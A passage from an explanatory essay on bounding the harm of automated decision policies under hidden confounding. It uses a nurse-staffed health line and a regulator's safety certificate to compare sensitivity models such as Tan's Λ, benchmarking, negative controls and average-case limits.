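An analyst without a trial can at least check how a policy chosen at one Λ would perform under stronger confounding. In the hormone data, a policy chosen at Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true limit was 1.1 or 1.2. One chosen at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and gave up little if the confounding was weaker than that. A regulator can therefore test an operator's policy at a higher Λ than the operator used to choose it.

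### Sharper bounds and better estimates

Kallus and Zhou let the weights of the logged cases vary independently, as Zhao and colleagues did, so their bound isn't sharp. Someone who chooses a policy using a loose bound will turn down improvements that the data support.

In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024) were the first to prove that a policy learned from the sharp bound can, with enough data, reach the best worst-case value in its class. They replace the infinitely many constraints behind the sharp bound with a finite number built from kernels (functions that measure how similar two cases are). Finding the worst case is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. If the candidates are mixtures of a few existing policies, the search for the best mixture is also convex, so any local optimum is the best overall.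 The framework also handles continuous actions, such as drug doses, and limits on confounding other than Tan's.

Kallus and Zhou's method needs propensity estimates whose error halves each time the log becomes four times as large, but flexible machine-learning models often improve more slowly. The estimator in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still works if halving the error takes almost sixteen times as much data.

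Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for the sharp bound, so that the analyst no longer has to solve for the worst confounding at every step of the search. They combine it with an estimator that has the lowest possible variance in large samples. They compared methods on simulated data in which they knew the true Λ and supplied it to the robust methods. The regrets below are relative to a policy that picks actions at random, averaged over ten runs:

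| True Λ | Weighting, no confounding assumed | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

The ordinary method still performed best under weak confounding, but the sharp method was best from Λ = 4 upwards. At Λ = 10, it outperformed the older robust method by a factor of four.

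Because the true Λ is unknown in practice, Hess and colleagues also tested their method with assumed values from 1 to 100 while keeping the true value at 7. Their method beat a standard method that ignored confounding, even when the assumed value was 100.

They then deliberately introduced confounding into data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They dropped 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. At Λ = 24, their method found the best treatment policy of those compared, but it did poorly when Λ was very small. An analyst without the trial would have had no obvious reason to choose 24.

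Worst-case reasoning can also improve the scores people use to make decisions. For instance, US housing authorities rank homeless people by a survey-based vulnerability score, while caseworkers act on things they hear in conversation and never log. In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) fit scores that predict as well as possible under the worst confounding within Λ. They also require the reweighted cases to resemble the whole population, and assume that caseworkers' extra information did not, on average, make their decisions worse.

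The robust scores were tested on 15 public datasets, with 1,500 training cases from each and artificial confounding. The main measure was calibration error, the typical gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Under the strongest confounding, the error was 0.167, which was 28.9% lower than the 0.235 for a standard method that combines weighting with an outcome model. Under milder confounding, adding the extra conditions to Tan's limit cut the error from 0.132 to 0.119. Under the strongest confounding, however, Tan's limit alone gave a slightly lower calibration error (0.163), although it ranked people less accurately. The robust scores also did worse when they allowed for confounding that was absent. With no confounding, their error was 0.115 when they allowed for a Λ of about 55, compared with 0.061 for ordinary weighting.

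### When two policies mostly agree

Suppose the health line has a second class of 1,000 callers. In the log, 500 of them got self-care advice, of whom 5 entered hospital, and 500 got a referral, of whom 1 did. The operator is considering two updates to the software. Both would give self-care advice to all 10,000 callers in the original class. In the second class, update A would advise self-care for everyone and update B would refer everyone. At Λ = 3, the possible numbers of admissions are:

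| | Update A | Update B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | 8.7 to 14 | 8.7 to 14 | 0 |
| Second class | 6.7 to 20 | 1.3 to 4 | 2.7 to 18.7 |
| Both classes | 15.3 to 34 | 10 to 18 | 2.7 to 18.7 |

Update B would lead to at least 2.7 fewer admissions than update A, even though neither total is known precisely. The ranges for the two totals overlap, so the totals alone don't show which update is safer. But callers in the original class would get identical advice under both updates, so their admissions, however many there are, cancel out of the comparison.

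*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to measures such as accuracy and the true positive rate, the share of people who need a service whom a policy selects for it. These measures are uncertain even for the policy that produced the log, because nobody observes the relevant outcome for people it did not select. Cases that neither policy would select contribute the same unknown amount to both sides of the comparison, so bounding the difference directly removes that amount. This helps most when those cases are the most uncertain. In a simulation, the direct method could confirm a difference in true positive rates up to Λ = 2.3, while bounding each policy separately could confirm it only up to 1.4. The direct method has no advantage for measures computed only from selected cases, such as the share of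 selected people who needed the service.

Guerdan and colleagues also compared two ways of enrolling patients in a care programme for people at high risk. In the logged data, physicians decided with the help of an algorithmic risk score. The proposed policy let the algorithm decide alone. At Λ = 1.2, the direct comparison showed that the algorithm alone would do worse at leaving out only patients who did not need the programme. This held overall and in every subgroup except white patients under 65, whereas separate bounds on the two policies were conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. A worst-case comparison can therefore provide conclusive evidence against automation as well as for it.

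However, the bounds in this example were too wide to use on the full dataset, a synthetic version of about 48,000 real records, because physicians had enrolled only about 1% of patients. The researchers therefore built a smaller sample in which 18% were enrolled. Cancellation removes only the uncertainty that two policies share, and a policy that would enrol many more people than the physicians did shares little of it with theirs.

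Kallus and Zhou multiply each outcome by the difference between the two policies' probabilities, so cases on which the policies agree drop out. Hess and colleagues instead subtract the baseline's best case from the new policy's worst case, so cases on which the policies agree can still add to the regret bound. The result is a safe upper limit on regret, but it can be positive even when the baseline is compared with itself.

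### Does caution freeze the status quo?

Critics reply that the method is biased towards existing practice. If a policy can treat every recorded context separately, minimising worst-case regret means keeping the baseline decision wherever the range for the effect includes zero. The range widens as Λ grows, so a large enough Λ usually leaves every decision unchanged. Hess and colleagues found that Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returned to the baseline as they raised Λ. On the health line, a regulator who insisted on Λ = 4 would leave the nurses' referrals in place, whether they help callers or harm them.

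Part of the freezing comes from loose bounds, and sharper ones reduce it. The rest depends on the choice of criterion. An analyst can minimise the worst-case loss itself instead of the worst-case regret, and then current practice is merely one candidate among others. Jin and colleagues develop both criteria. (Current practice keeps an advantage even so, because the log shows its results directly while every alternative has a range.)

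Allowing for confounding sometimes leads to more intervention. Jin and colleagues applied their method to Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families. The standard policy would have enrolled no children, whereas the robust policy gave priority to those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. In a job-training programme, by contrast, the standard policy would have trained nearly everyone, and the robust policy became more selective as the allowance for confounding grew.

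Manski's work on treatment choice measures regret against the best choice in hindsight, not against current practice, so failing to adopt a good policy also counts as a mistake. For the 2,000 referred callers at Λ = 5, self-care advice could have led to anything from 5.6 fewer admissions to 4 more. If a share d of such callers switch to self-care, the regret is 5.6 × (1 − d) in the most favourable case and 4 × d in the least favourable one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at d = 0.58, so this rule would move 58% of the callers to self-care advice. Minimising the worst-case regret against current practice would move none. A regulator might reasonably dislike Manski's rule because it risks extra admissions for a chance of fewer.

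### Better than now, or below a ceiling

Most of this work doesn't address what a safety certificate requires, which is that a policy's worst case stay below a set limit. Minimax regret can show that a policy is better than the current one, but a policy can meet either standard without meeting the other.

At Λ = 5, advising self-care for everyone would lead to at most 18 admissions per 10,000 callers. The policy would stay below the ceiling of 20 but could be worse than current practice, which leads to 14. If 30 of the referred callers had entered hospital instead of 6, current practice would lead to 38 admissions. The proposal would then be an improvement even at Λ = 10, where its worst case is 28, although it could still exceed the ceiling.

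The relative test is often easier to pass than an absolute ceiling because uncertainty about cases that both policies would treat alike cancels out, whereas under a ceiling it counts in full. The relative test suits a regulator who already tolerates the current practice and is deciding whether to allow a replacement. It is of little use when the AI system does something that nobody did before, or when the current practice is itself unacceptable.

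Either test can approve a harmful policy if its Λ is too small. With 6 admissions among the referred callers, the proposal passes both tests at Λ = 2, even though it would have raised admissions from 14 to about 23 with the nurse who listened to voices.

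## The case that the confounding limit must first be measured

The worst-case bound depends on the log and on Λ, which somebody has to choose. The log alone is not enough to determine whether the chosen Λ is large enough, so some people who accept the calculation think a bound is no more trustworthy than the evidence for its Λ. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis as specifying plausible strengths for hidden confounding. Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators*, think this difficulty is probably the main reason so few analysts use Tan's model.

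### Does Λ need an interpretation?

An analyst can compute the breakdown value without any idea of what the hidden confounder might be, but fixing a cutoff in advance means judging which values of Λ are plausible, which Tan considered very hard. Statisticians and economists disagree about whether that judgement is necessary. Jun and Zincenko (2026) set out the two positions in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*. One view, which goes back to Rosenbaum and was followed by the economists Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier, is that a sensitivity parameter doesn't always need an interpretation, because the analysis is meant to allow that the baseline assumption may be false for any reason. This view has some merit, because an analyst who has to name a mechanism will leave out the confounders that nobody has thought of. The economist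 James Heckman, however, argued in 2000 that sensitivity analysis would have more influence if it relied on explicit, interpretable economic models. Jun and Zincenko agree, because a researcher who doesn't know what a deviation represents can't say how likely it is.

Heckman's side has the better case for a certificate, because a regulator must either approve or refuse the policy and so must decide whether Λ could plausibly reach the breakdown value.

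An interpretable parameter can still be hard to use. Jun and Zincenko replace the odds ratio with the number of hidden types of people in the population. That number is easy to understand, but few people could say whether it is two or three. In a well-known set of job-training data, their estimate of the effect of training is about 0.07 with a single type. The data are compatible with two, three or four types. With two, the effect is either 0.28 or 0.56, and with three or more the method gives only a version of Manski's very wide bounds.

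Λ has a further problem, which is that its meaning changes with the recorded context. Imagine a different nurse on the health line, who takes into account whether the caller has company at home:

| Callers | Number | Got self-care advice | Odds of self-care advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With company, sounding well | 4,500 | 4,250 | 17 |
| With company, sounding unwell | 500 | 250 | 1 |
| Alone | 5,000 | 3,500 | 2.3 |
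| All callers | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4 |

If the log records neither whether the caller sounded unwell nor whether the caller had company, the nominal odds of self-care advice are 4 for everyone. The true odds run from 1 to 17, so a Λ of 4.25 covers them all. Now suppose the operator updates the software to record whether the caller has company. Among callers with company, 4,500 of 5,000 got self-care advice, so their nominal odds are 9. Those among them who sounded unwell still had true odds of 1, and covering them takes a Λ of 9. Making the log more complete has more than doubled the required Λ, so a regulator who had settled on Λ = 5, which was enough before the update, would now need a larger value.

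Baitairian and colleagues call Λ a "paradoxical" measure for this reason, and they credit the observation to earlier work by Robins. They also warn against using a value of Λ from another study unless both studies recorded the same covariates.

Even two analyses with the same breakdown value may deserve different degrees of trust. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, construct two studies with similar effect estimates. A standard sensitivity analysis rates them almost equally robust, at 83.3% and 83.8% on its scale. In one of them, however, a recorded covariate predicts the exposure much more strongly. That covariate is an imperfect stand-in for a hidden confounder, in the way that a poverty index stands in for a person's whole social position. For linear regression, they show that the remaining bias is:

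bias = (effect of U on the outcome) × (error variance of the stand-in) × b / v

Here b is the coefficient of the stand-in when it predicts the exposure, and v is the variance in the exposure that the stand-in leaves unexplained. An analyst can compute b/v from the data, and a large value is a warning. Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking in American health surveys. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model using age, race, education and poverty predicted which men smoked with a score of 0.61 in 1971–74 and about 0.70 in 2015–16. Smoking has become more closely tied to social position, so a study of smoking and lung cancer would be more vulnerable to hidden confounding if it used recent data.

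### Benchmarking against recorded information

The simplest way to estimate Λ is to ask people who know how the decisions were made. Baitairian and colleagues suggest asking whether the odds of the action could really change by a factor of Λ between similar people who differed in something unrecorded. On the health line, this would mean asking the nurses how much less often they give self-care advice to someone who sounds breathless. But their answers may be biased, and an operator who wants approval would prefer a low number.

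Benchmarking uses the log instead. The analyst pretends that a recorded covariate was hidden and measures how much confounding it would have caused:

1. Estimate each case's propensity from all the recorded covariates.
2. Drop one covariate and estimate the propensities again.
3. For each case, divide the odds from step 1 by the odds from step 2.
4. Take the largest factor by which the odds moved, in either direction. This is the covariate's benchmark.
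5. Put the covariate back and repeat with the others.

Analysts usually report the highest benchmark and take it as a guide to the Λ of the real hidden confounder.

Suppose that none of the health line's 10,000 callers reported a fever, and that the log also includes 5,000 callers who did but were otherwise the same. Of the callers with a fever, 2,000 got self-care advice. The odds of getting that advice were 4 without a fever and 2/3 with one. If the software had not recorded fever, the two groups would have looked the same, and 10,000 of the 15,000 callers would have gotten the advice, which gives odds of 2. Recording fever doubles those odds for callers without a fever and divides them by 3 for callers with one. The benchmark for fever is the larger factor, 3.

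Even if fever is the strongest recorded covariate, a hidden one can have more influence. The original nurse referred callers mostly by how they sounded. Accounting for the voice required a Λ of 12, and the policy would have led to 2.3 admissions per 1,000. An operator using fever as the benchmark would have set Λ = 3, where the worst case for the original class is 1.4 admissions per 1,000. The breakdown value of 6 is twice that benchmark, so the safety margin would have looked good. The benchmark measured fever's influence correctly, but there was little reason to expect the voice to be only as strong, because software records what callers can report in answer to a question, and a nurse listens in to catch everything else.

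Published analyses rely on the same comparison. Baitairian and colleagues describe an analysis of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, in which the analysts consulted an experienced radiologist, who expected any hidden confounding to be weaker than the influence of tumour size. Tumour size had a benchmark of about 1.2, so the analysts concluded that Λ was below 1.2. Baitairian and colleagues advise caution, because the benchmark for tumour size depends on what else the analysts adjusted for. It would probably have been different if they could also have adjusted for the hidden confounder.

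Benchmarks can also count against a finding. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) reanalyzes data on right heart catheterization, in which the procedure seemed to lower survival. Of 47 recorded covariates, only eight or nine, depending on the method, had benchmarks below the breakdown value. A hidden factor no stronger than a typical recorded one could therefore account for the apparent harm. This argument is more persuasive than the tamoxifen one because it assumes only that doctors might know one more thing as important as a typical recorded covariate.

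Several technical problems can distort the benchmarks. If a log contains both "reported a fever" and "temperature above 38°C", dropping either one barely moves the odds, because the other still carries the information. The benchmark for each would be close to 1 even if fever decided most referrals. Dropping related covariates together avoids this, and Baitairian and colleagues recommend trying all combinations. Benchmarks also depend on how propensities are estimated. Since step 4 takes the largest movement over all cases, a single propensity close to 0 or 1 can determine the result.

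Sampling error can also make the comparison with a benchmark inconclusive. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) considers whether the death of a sibling lowers a child's educational attainment. The disability of the sibling who died is a possible hidden factor, and the benchmark is whether the mother gave birth as a teenager. Within the confidence limits, the effect of a teenage birth could be as large as −0.383, while that of a sibling's death could be as small as −0.344.

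### Building the benchmark into the model

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, object that analysts usually add the benchmark as an afterthought, without justifying their choice of covariates or allowing for error in the benchmark itself. Their calibrated models put it into the assumption:

hidden confounding ≤ k × measured confounding

Measured confounding is the effect of leaving out recorded covariates, for example the largest effect of leaving out any one of them. The analyst then varies k, and people can discuss k = 2 as "twice as strong as anything we recorded". McClean and colleagues write k as Γ, but it isn't Rosenbaum's Γ.

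They illustrate the approach with 5,000 births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. After adjustment, babies of mothers who smoked weighed 272 grams less on average. The strongest recorded confounder was the parents' education, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. Hidden confounding would have to be almost six times as strong as that to account for all 272 grams, but the confidence interval for the effect includes zero once hidden confounding is about three times as strong.

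The benchmark of 47 grams is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 118. If the true figure were 118 grams, a k of 2.3 would be enough to account for the whole estimate. The usual method treats the 47 grams as exact. When k was above 2, this made the confidence intervals too narrow, so the finding looked more robust than it was. When k was below 2, the intervals were sometimes too wide.

One of their models limits Rosenbaum's odds ratio, Γ, on a logarithmic scale. On the health line, the odds of self-care advice differ by a factor of 6 between callers with and without a fever, so the model allows Γ to be as high as 6^k. With k = 1, the limit is 6 and the worst case for the original class is 1.99 admissions per 1,000, just below the ceiling. With k = 2, the limit is 36 and the worst case is about 7.8. The actual rate under the new policy would be 2.3, so the regulator would approve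 a harmful policy with k = 1 and reject it with k = 2. The regulator now has to choose k instead of Λ, which may be easier to discuss, but the logged data don't determine k either.

McClean and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can abuse the method by picking covariates that make the k needed to overturn a result look large. An operator seeking approval has an obvious motive to do this. If measured confounding is defined as an average over the covariates rather than the maximum, the operator could also lower it by recording covariates that barely matter. A regulator would therefore have to fix the covariates and the definition of measured confounding before seeing any results.

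### A benchmark checked against an experiment

Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, show what such an analysis might look like in a company. The travel platform Booking.com wants to know whether customers who add a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking make more hotel bookings over the next six months. It can't run a simple experiment, because that would force customers to take products they may not want. Business travellers may be more likely both to order a taxi and to book again, so the analysts have to adjust for the purpose of the trip. Customer loyalty could also raise both, but the data may not capture it well.

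Their method doesn't use Λ. It splits the strength of the hidden confounder into parts:

|bias| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y describes how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the confounder would explain, and C_D describes how much the confounder would improve predictions of who takes the action. The correlation ρ measures how closely these two influences are related, and analysts often set it to 1 to be safe. S comes from the data. This split suits the way people at the company might discuss loyalty, because they can ask separately how strongly loyalty affects taxi orders and how strongly it affects later bookings. But the study uses simulated data for confidentiality, so it can't show whether anyone at Booking.com would answer those questions correctly.

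Microsoft had data that could test such answers. In December 2022 it switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of computers while other users could turn the same feature on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tried to recover the experimental results from the voluntary adopters, who used their computers more often and more intensively than other people. They looked at one general measure of performance and at the measure that the feature was meant to change. (The published data don't reveal what these were.)

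Once Young and Dillon had removed the 32% of computers with poor overlap and tuned their models carefully, all five of their estimation methods agreed with the experiment on the general measure, within sampling error. Every method failed on the targeted measure. The best estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of the outcome, whereas the experiment showed a 43% fall. They suspect a hidden confounder, because the recorded characteristics predicted this outcome among adopters barely better than guessing.

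They then ran a sensitivity analysis of the kind used in the Booking.com study, with ρ set to 0.5:

| | General measure | Targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the estimate match the experiment? | Yes | No, 54% instead of 43% |
| Share of remaining variation a hidden confounder must explain to reduce the effect to zero | 1.31% | 74.8% |
| Verdict of the sensitivity analysis | Fragile | Robust |

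The analysis rated the correct estimate as fragile and the biased one as robust. Young and Dillon attribute this to the size of the effects. The feature barely changed the general measure, so even a weak confounder could have produced the whole effect. Its effect on the targeted measure was so large that no plausible confounder could have reduced it to zero, and the experiment confirmed a large fall. The analysis was right about whether there was any effect, but that has little to do with whether the estimate is accurate.

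A safety regulator can avoid part of this problem by testing against the ceiling instead of zero, and Young and Dillon recommend checking other thresholds, such as the cost of the treatment. But their benchmark also failed. It was a hidden confounder as influential as total device usage, the strongest recorded confounder for the general measure. Such a confounder would have moved the targeted estimate by about one percentage point, while the actual error was eleven points. Someone who needed the feature to reduce the outcome by at least 50% would have seen an estimated reduction of 54%, allowed for a confounder as strong as the benchmark, and approved a feature that reduced the outcome by only 43%.

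The Windows analysis covers one product and two outcomes, and it didn't use Tan's model. Young and Dillon note that in an earlier comparison on job-training data, the estimates that looked most fragile were also the most biased. Even so, the Windows data are direct evidence that a hidden confounder can be far stronger than the strongest recorded one, in a company that had chosen its standard covariates for this kind of analysis.

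### Lower bounds from control outcomes and trials

Benchmarking measures only recorded confounders, so it can't determine how strong the hidden one is. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hidden yet quantifiable* that the true strength can differ from the benchmark by any amount, even with unlimited data. Two other methods look for traces of the hidden confounder.

One method uses a negative control outcome, which the action can't affect but which shares hidden causes with the action. In a study of whether flu vaccination prevents hospital stays for flu, hospital stays for injuries could serve as this outcome. If vaccinated people also have fewer hospital stays for injuries, the vaccine can't be the reason, so the two groups must have differed in some other way.

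Baitairian and colleagues turn this idea into what they believe is the first working procedure for Tan's model. Starting at Λ = 1, the analyst computes the range for the action's effect on the control outcome and raises Λ until the range includes zero. Any smaller Λ would imply that the action affects the control outcome, which it can't, so the true Λ must be at least this large. With several control outcomes, the analyst uses the largest Λ found.

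On the health line, the control outcome might be an operation that the caller had booked before phoning and that was due in the next six months. Suppose 2% of the callers who got self-care advice had such an operation, and 6% of those who got a referral. The advice can't have caused the difference, so the referred callers must already have been less healthy, and Λ must be at least 3. This assumes that the hidden factors behind booked operations also affect emergency admissions. If something else leads to both referrals and operations, the method may overstate the confounding that matters.

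De Bartolomeis and colleagues use a randomised trial instead. Earlier tests compared a trial with observational data to detect any hidden confounding, so with enough data they reject a study over a trivial amount. The new test checks whether the confounding exceeds a given Λ. If it doesn't, the range computed from the log at that Λ must contain the effect measured in the trial, apart from sampling error. The analyst tries increasing values of Λ, and the smallest one the test doesn't reject is a lower bound on the true Λ.

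The test needs a properly randomised trial whose participants resemble people in the log. It also assumes that people with the same recorded context respond to the action the same way, on average, in the trial and in the log. Suitable pairs of data are rare, and Baitairian and colleagues cite three, including the Women's Health Initiative. Regulators of medicines are relatively well placed because an approved drug has normally been tested in a trial.

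Suppose the health line gives self-care advice to 5,000 randomly chosen callers from the original class and the nurse can't override it. Twelve of them enter hospital, or 2.4 per 1,000. At a given Λ, the log allows at most 0.8 + 0.2Λ admissions per 1,000, so 2.4 would require a Λ of 8. But twelve admissions are few, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.2 per 1,000. The lower end requires a Λ of only 2.2. (This treats the log's own rates as exact, and allowing for error in them would lower the figure further.)

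The trial therefore refutes an operator's claim that Λ is at most 2, but not a claim that it is at most 5, even though 5 is also too low for this nurse and would lead the regulator to certify the policy. When a trial fails to refute a value of Λ, that is weak evidence that the value is large enough, particularly if the trial is small or the harm is rare.

A bigger trial narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The test compares averages, so it can't detect confounding that makes the policy look safer for some callers and more dangerous for others by the same amount. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found in simulations that the lower bound comes close to the true value only if the hidden confounder is strongly related to the outcomes. And if a trial is large enough to measure the harm rate precisely, the regulator doesn't need Λ for the callers it covers.

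None of these methods can measure Λ, so the demand to measure it before relying on it cannot be met literally. Control outcomes and trials can show that a proposed limit is too low, and a regulator could reasonably refuse any certificate whose Λ falls below the lower bound they establish. To show that a limit is high enough, the operator has to argue from knowledge of how the actions came about. That argument has to cover every call to which the certificate applies, including night calls if the trial ran only during the day, when different nurses were listening.

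## The case that one limit for every case is the wrong assumption

Tan's limit, Λ, has to hold for every decision in the log. Critics object that hidden information probably affects a few decisions heavily and most hardly at all, so a Λ large enough for those few overstates the confounding in the rest.

Suppose another nurse on the health line overrides the software more or less at random, except when a caller is gasping for breath. Of the 10,000 callers, 100 are gasping, and the nurse refers 96 of them and misses four. The odds that a gasping caller gets self-care advice are therefore 1/24, so Λ must be 96 to cover this group, while 1.05 would be enough for the other 9,900 callers. At Λ = 96, the worst case is 20 admissions per 1,000, or 200 in all, with 192 of them among referred callers, even though the nurse had a hidden reason for only 96 referrals. If the nurse had referred all 100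 gasping callers, no finite Λ would cover them, and the bound would return to Manski's 200.8 per 1,000.

A larger log makes this worse, as Huang and Pimentel (2023) point out in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds*. They consider a normally distributed hidden factor in a standard logistic model of who gets the action. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in the factor multiplies the odds of getting the action by 1.65. The most extreme case then typically needs a Λ of about 7 in a log of 10,000 cases and about 15 in a log of ten million, although the factor is no stronger. Over the whole population, no finite Λ is large enough.

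Letting the limit vary answers part of the objection. Zhang and colleagues write Tan's model with limits that may differ between recorded contexts, so a regulator could allow more confounding for elderly callers than for young ones. This doesn't help with the gasping callers, because the log does not record which callers were gasping.

### Limits on the average

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, limit the typical error in the weights instead of the largest one. For each logged case that got the action, they take the ratio of the nominal propensity to the true propensity, which is the factor by which the case's weight should change. These factors always average 1. Their squares average more than 1 if there is hidden confounding, and the model assumes that this average is at most Σ (Sigma):

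average of [ e(X) / e(X, U) ]² ≤ Σ

Σ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and Σ − 1 is the variance of the factors.

A job-training example illustrates the difference. Unrecorded motivation strongly affects enrolment among people with plenty of free time but hardly matters among people with none. As motivation becomes more influential, the required Λ rises to 19, even though most people's odds change far less. When each model was given its true parameter, the average limit produced a lower bound much closer to the truth.

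Huang and Pimentel use a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the weights w that the analyst can compute with the correct weights w*, which would also use the hidden confounder:

R² = 1 − variance of w / variance of w*

R² is the share of the variation in the correct weights that the recorded context misses. Take the log that also includes 5,000 callers with a fever, and suppose the original nurse acted on voices only among callers without one. If both sets of weights are scaled to average 1, the computed weights have a variance of 1 and the correct ones about 2.6, so R² is about 0.62. (The model does not work for a single class of callers, where the computed weights are all equal.) For a given R², the largest possible bias is:

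√(1 − c²) × √[ R² / (1 − R²) × variance of w × variance of Y ]

Here c is the correlation between the computed weights and the outcomes. Everything except R² comes from the log.

A third version limits the average departure within each recorded context. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, start from r, the nominal odds divided by the true odds, which Tan's model keeps between 1/Λ and Λ. They choose a convex function f that is zero when r = 1, and assume that the average of f(r) over the hidden confounder is at most ρ (rho) in every context, with a matching condition for the cases that did not get the action. The choice of f determines how heavily large departures count. With (r − 1)², one large departure counts for more than several small ones, while |r − 1|/2 counts each departure in proportion to its size. Ishikawa and colleagues use the same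 family of measures but, like Tan, compare propensities. Jin and colleagues derive their bounds by comparing the outcomes of cases that got the action with the outcomes the other cases would have had with it.

Average limits made the finding from the survey of fish eaters and blood mercury look more robust. In Zhang and Zhao's reanalysis, the estimated effect of eating fish stayed positive up to Λ = 8, but leaving out education or income changed at least one person's odds by more than a factor of 8, so a hidden factor like education could have overturned the finding. On the average scale, the effect stayed positive up to Σ = 1.9, and leaving out the same covariates gave values below 1.9. Huang and Pimentel reached a similar conclusion, as the effect stopped being statistically significant only at R² = 0.57, three times the benchmark of 0.19 for race, the strongest recorded covariate.

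Huang and Pimentel also show that the usual calculation for Tan's model can be too optimistic. In their toy example, two treated people have outcomes of 10 and 20, two untreated people have outcomes of −10 and 5, and the treatment has no effect. Reweighting the untreated people can only produce an average between −10 and 5, so at any Λ the estimated effect lies between 10 and 25, which excludes the true value of zero. Huang and Pimentel's own bounds can extend beyond the observed outcomes.

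### What an average can hide

Blood mercury varies among everyone in the survey, but very few callers to the health line enter hospital. An average limit works quite differently for the health-line data.

Zhang and Zhao derive their formulas for continuous outcomes, but the yes-or-no case is simple to work out for one class of callers. If p is the logged harm rate, then:

worst-case harm rate = p + √(Σ − 1) × √[ p(1 − p) ]

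The second square root is the standard deviation of the outcome. At 1 admission per 1,000 it is about 32 per 1,000, so even a small multiple of it far exceeds a ceiling of 2. These are the results for the original nurse, who listened to voices:

| How the limit is set | Λ | Worst case per 1,000 | Σ | Worst case per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ceiling | 6 | 2.0 | 1.001 | 2.0 |
| True value, with U as the potential outcome | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.0017 | 2.3 |
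| Benchmark from fever | 3 | 1.4 | 1.11 | 11.5 |
| True value, with U as the voice | 12 | 3.2 | 1.32 | 19.0 |

With a limit based on fever, the average model allows eight times as many admissions as Tan's. Its worst case can put nearly all of the error on the 8 admissions, each of which can count 11.5 times as much as before if the other 7,992 self-care calls each count about 1% less. Jin and colleagues' model behaves the same way. If f is r log r, which gives the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the fever benchmark allows about 21 admissions per 1,000.

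This supports those who want to keep the uniform limit, who can reply that an average hides the small group in which the harm occurs. The policy breaks the ceiling at Σ = 1.0017, which most readers would take to mean almost no confounding. No benchmark could prove to a regulator that Σ was below 1.001. Huang and Pimentel count it as an advantage that their model lets a few weights be badly wrong while the overall limit stays moderate, but this could concern a safety regulator because those weights may belong to the callers who would have entered hospital.

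A limit averaged across recorded contexts can also hide strong confounding in some of them. Suppose Σ is 1.1 for a whole log, and one class of callers makes up 1% of it. If all the permitted confounding fell on that class, the average square there could be as high as 11. The overall bound would still be valid, but it would reveal little about how safe the policy was for that class. Under Tan's limit, the analyst can compute a worst case for each class separately. The same is true under the limit of Jin and colleagues, because it holds within each recorded context.

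### A share of cases without any limit

Bonvini and Kennedy (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how many cases are confounded instead of how strongly. They assume that a share ε of cases may be confounded to any degree and that the rest are not confounded. In one of their examples, researchers want to know whether drinking in adolescence leads to liver disease, but have no data on parental smoking. It could affect both, but it confounds the comparison only for adolescents whose parents smoke at home. Sometimes the share is known, as in a database of American dialysis patients where a blood measurement that doctors use to choose treatment was missing for 10.6% of patients.

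This model suits the nurse who reacts only to gasping callers. Suppose the nurse referred all 100 of them, which is 1% of all calls. Nothing in the log limits what would have happened to them at home, so the worst case has all 100 entering hospital. The other 1,900 referred callers would have had the same rate as those who got self-care advice, or about 1.9 admissions. Together with the 8 in the log:

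(8 + 1.9 + 100) / 10,000 = 11 per 1,000

This is far below the worst case under Tan's model, but still more than five times the ceiling. Bonvini and Kennedy suggest reporting the smallest share of confounded cases that would overturn a conclusion, which is about 0.1% on the health line. The worst case reaches the ceiling when ten referrals have a hidden reason and exceeds it when eleven do.

The worst case depends on how many of the confounded calls are referrals. Bonvini and Kennedy's main version assumes that, given the context, the action is independent of whether a call was confounded. Only 20 of the 100 confounded calls would then be referrals, and the worst case would be 3 per 1,000. That assumption would be a poor one for a nurse whose hidden reasons lead to referrals. A variant in their appendix drops it and allows all 100 to be referrals, as in the calculation above.

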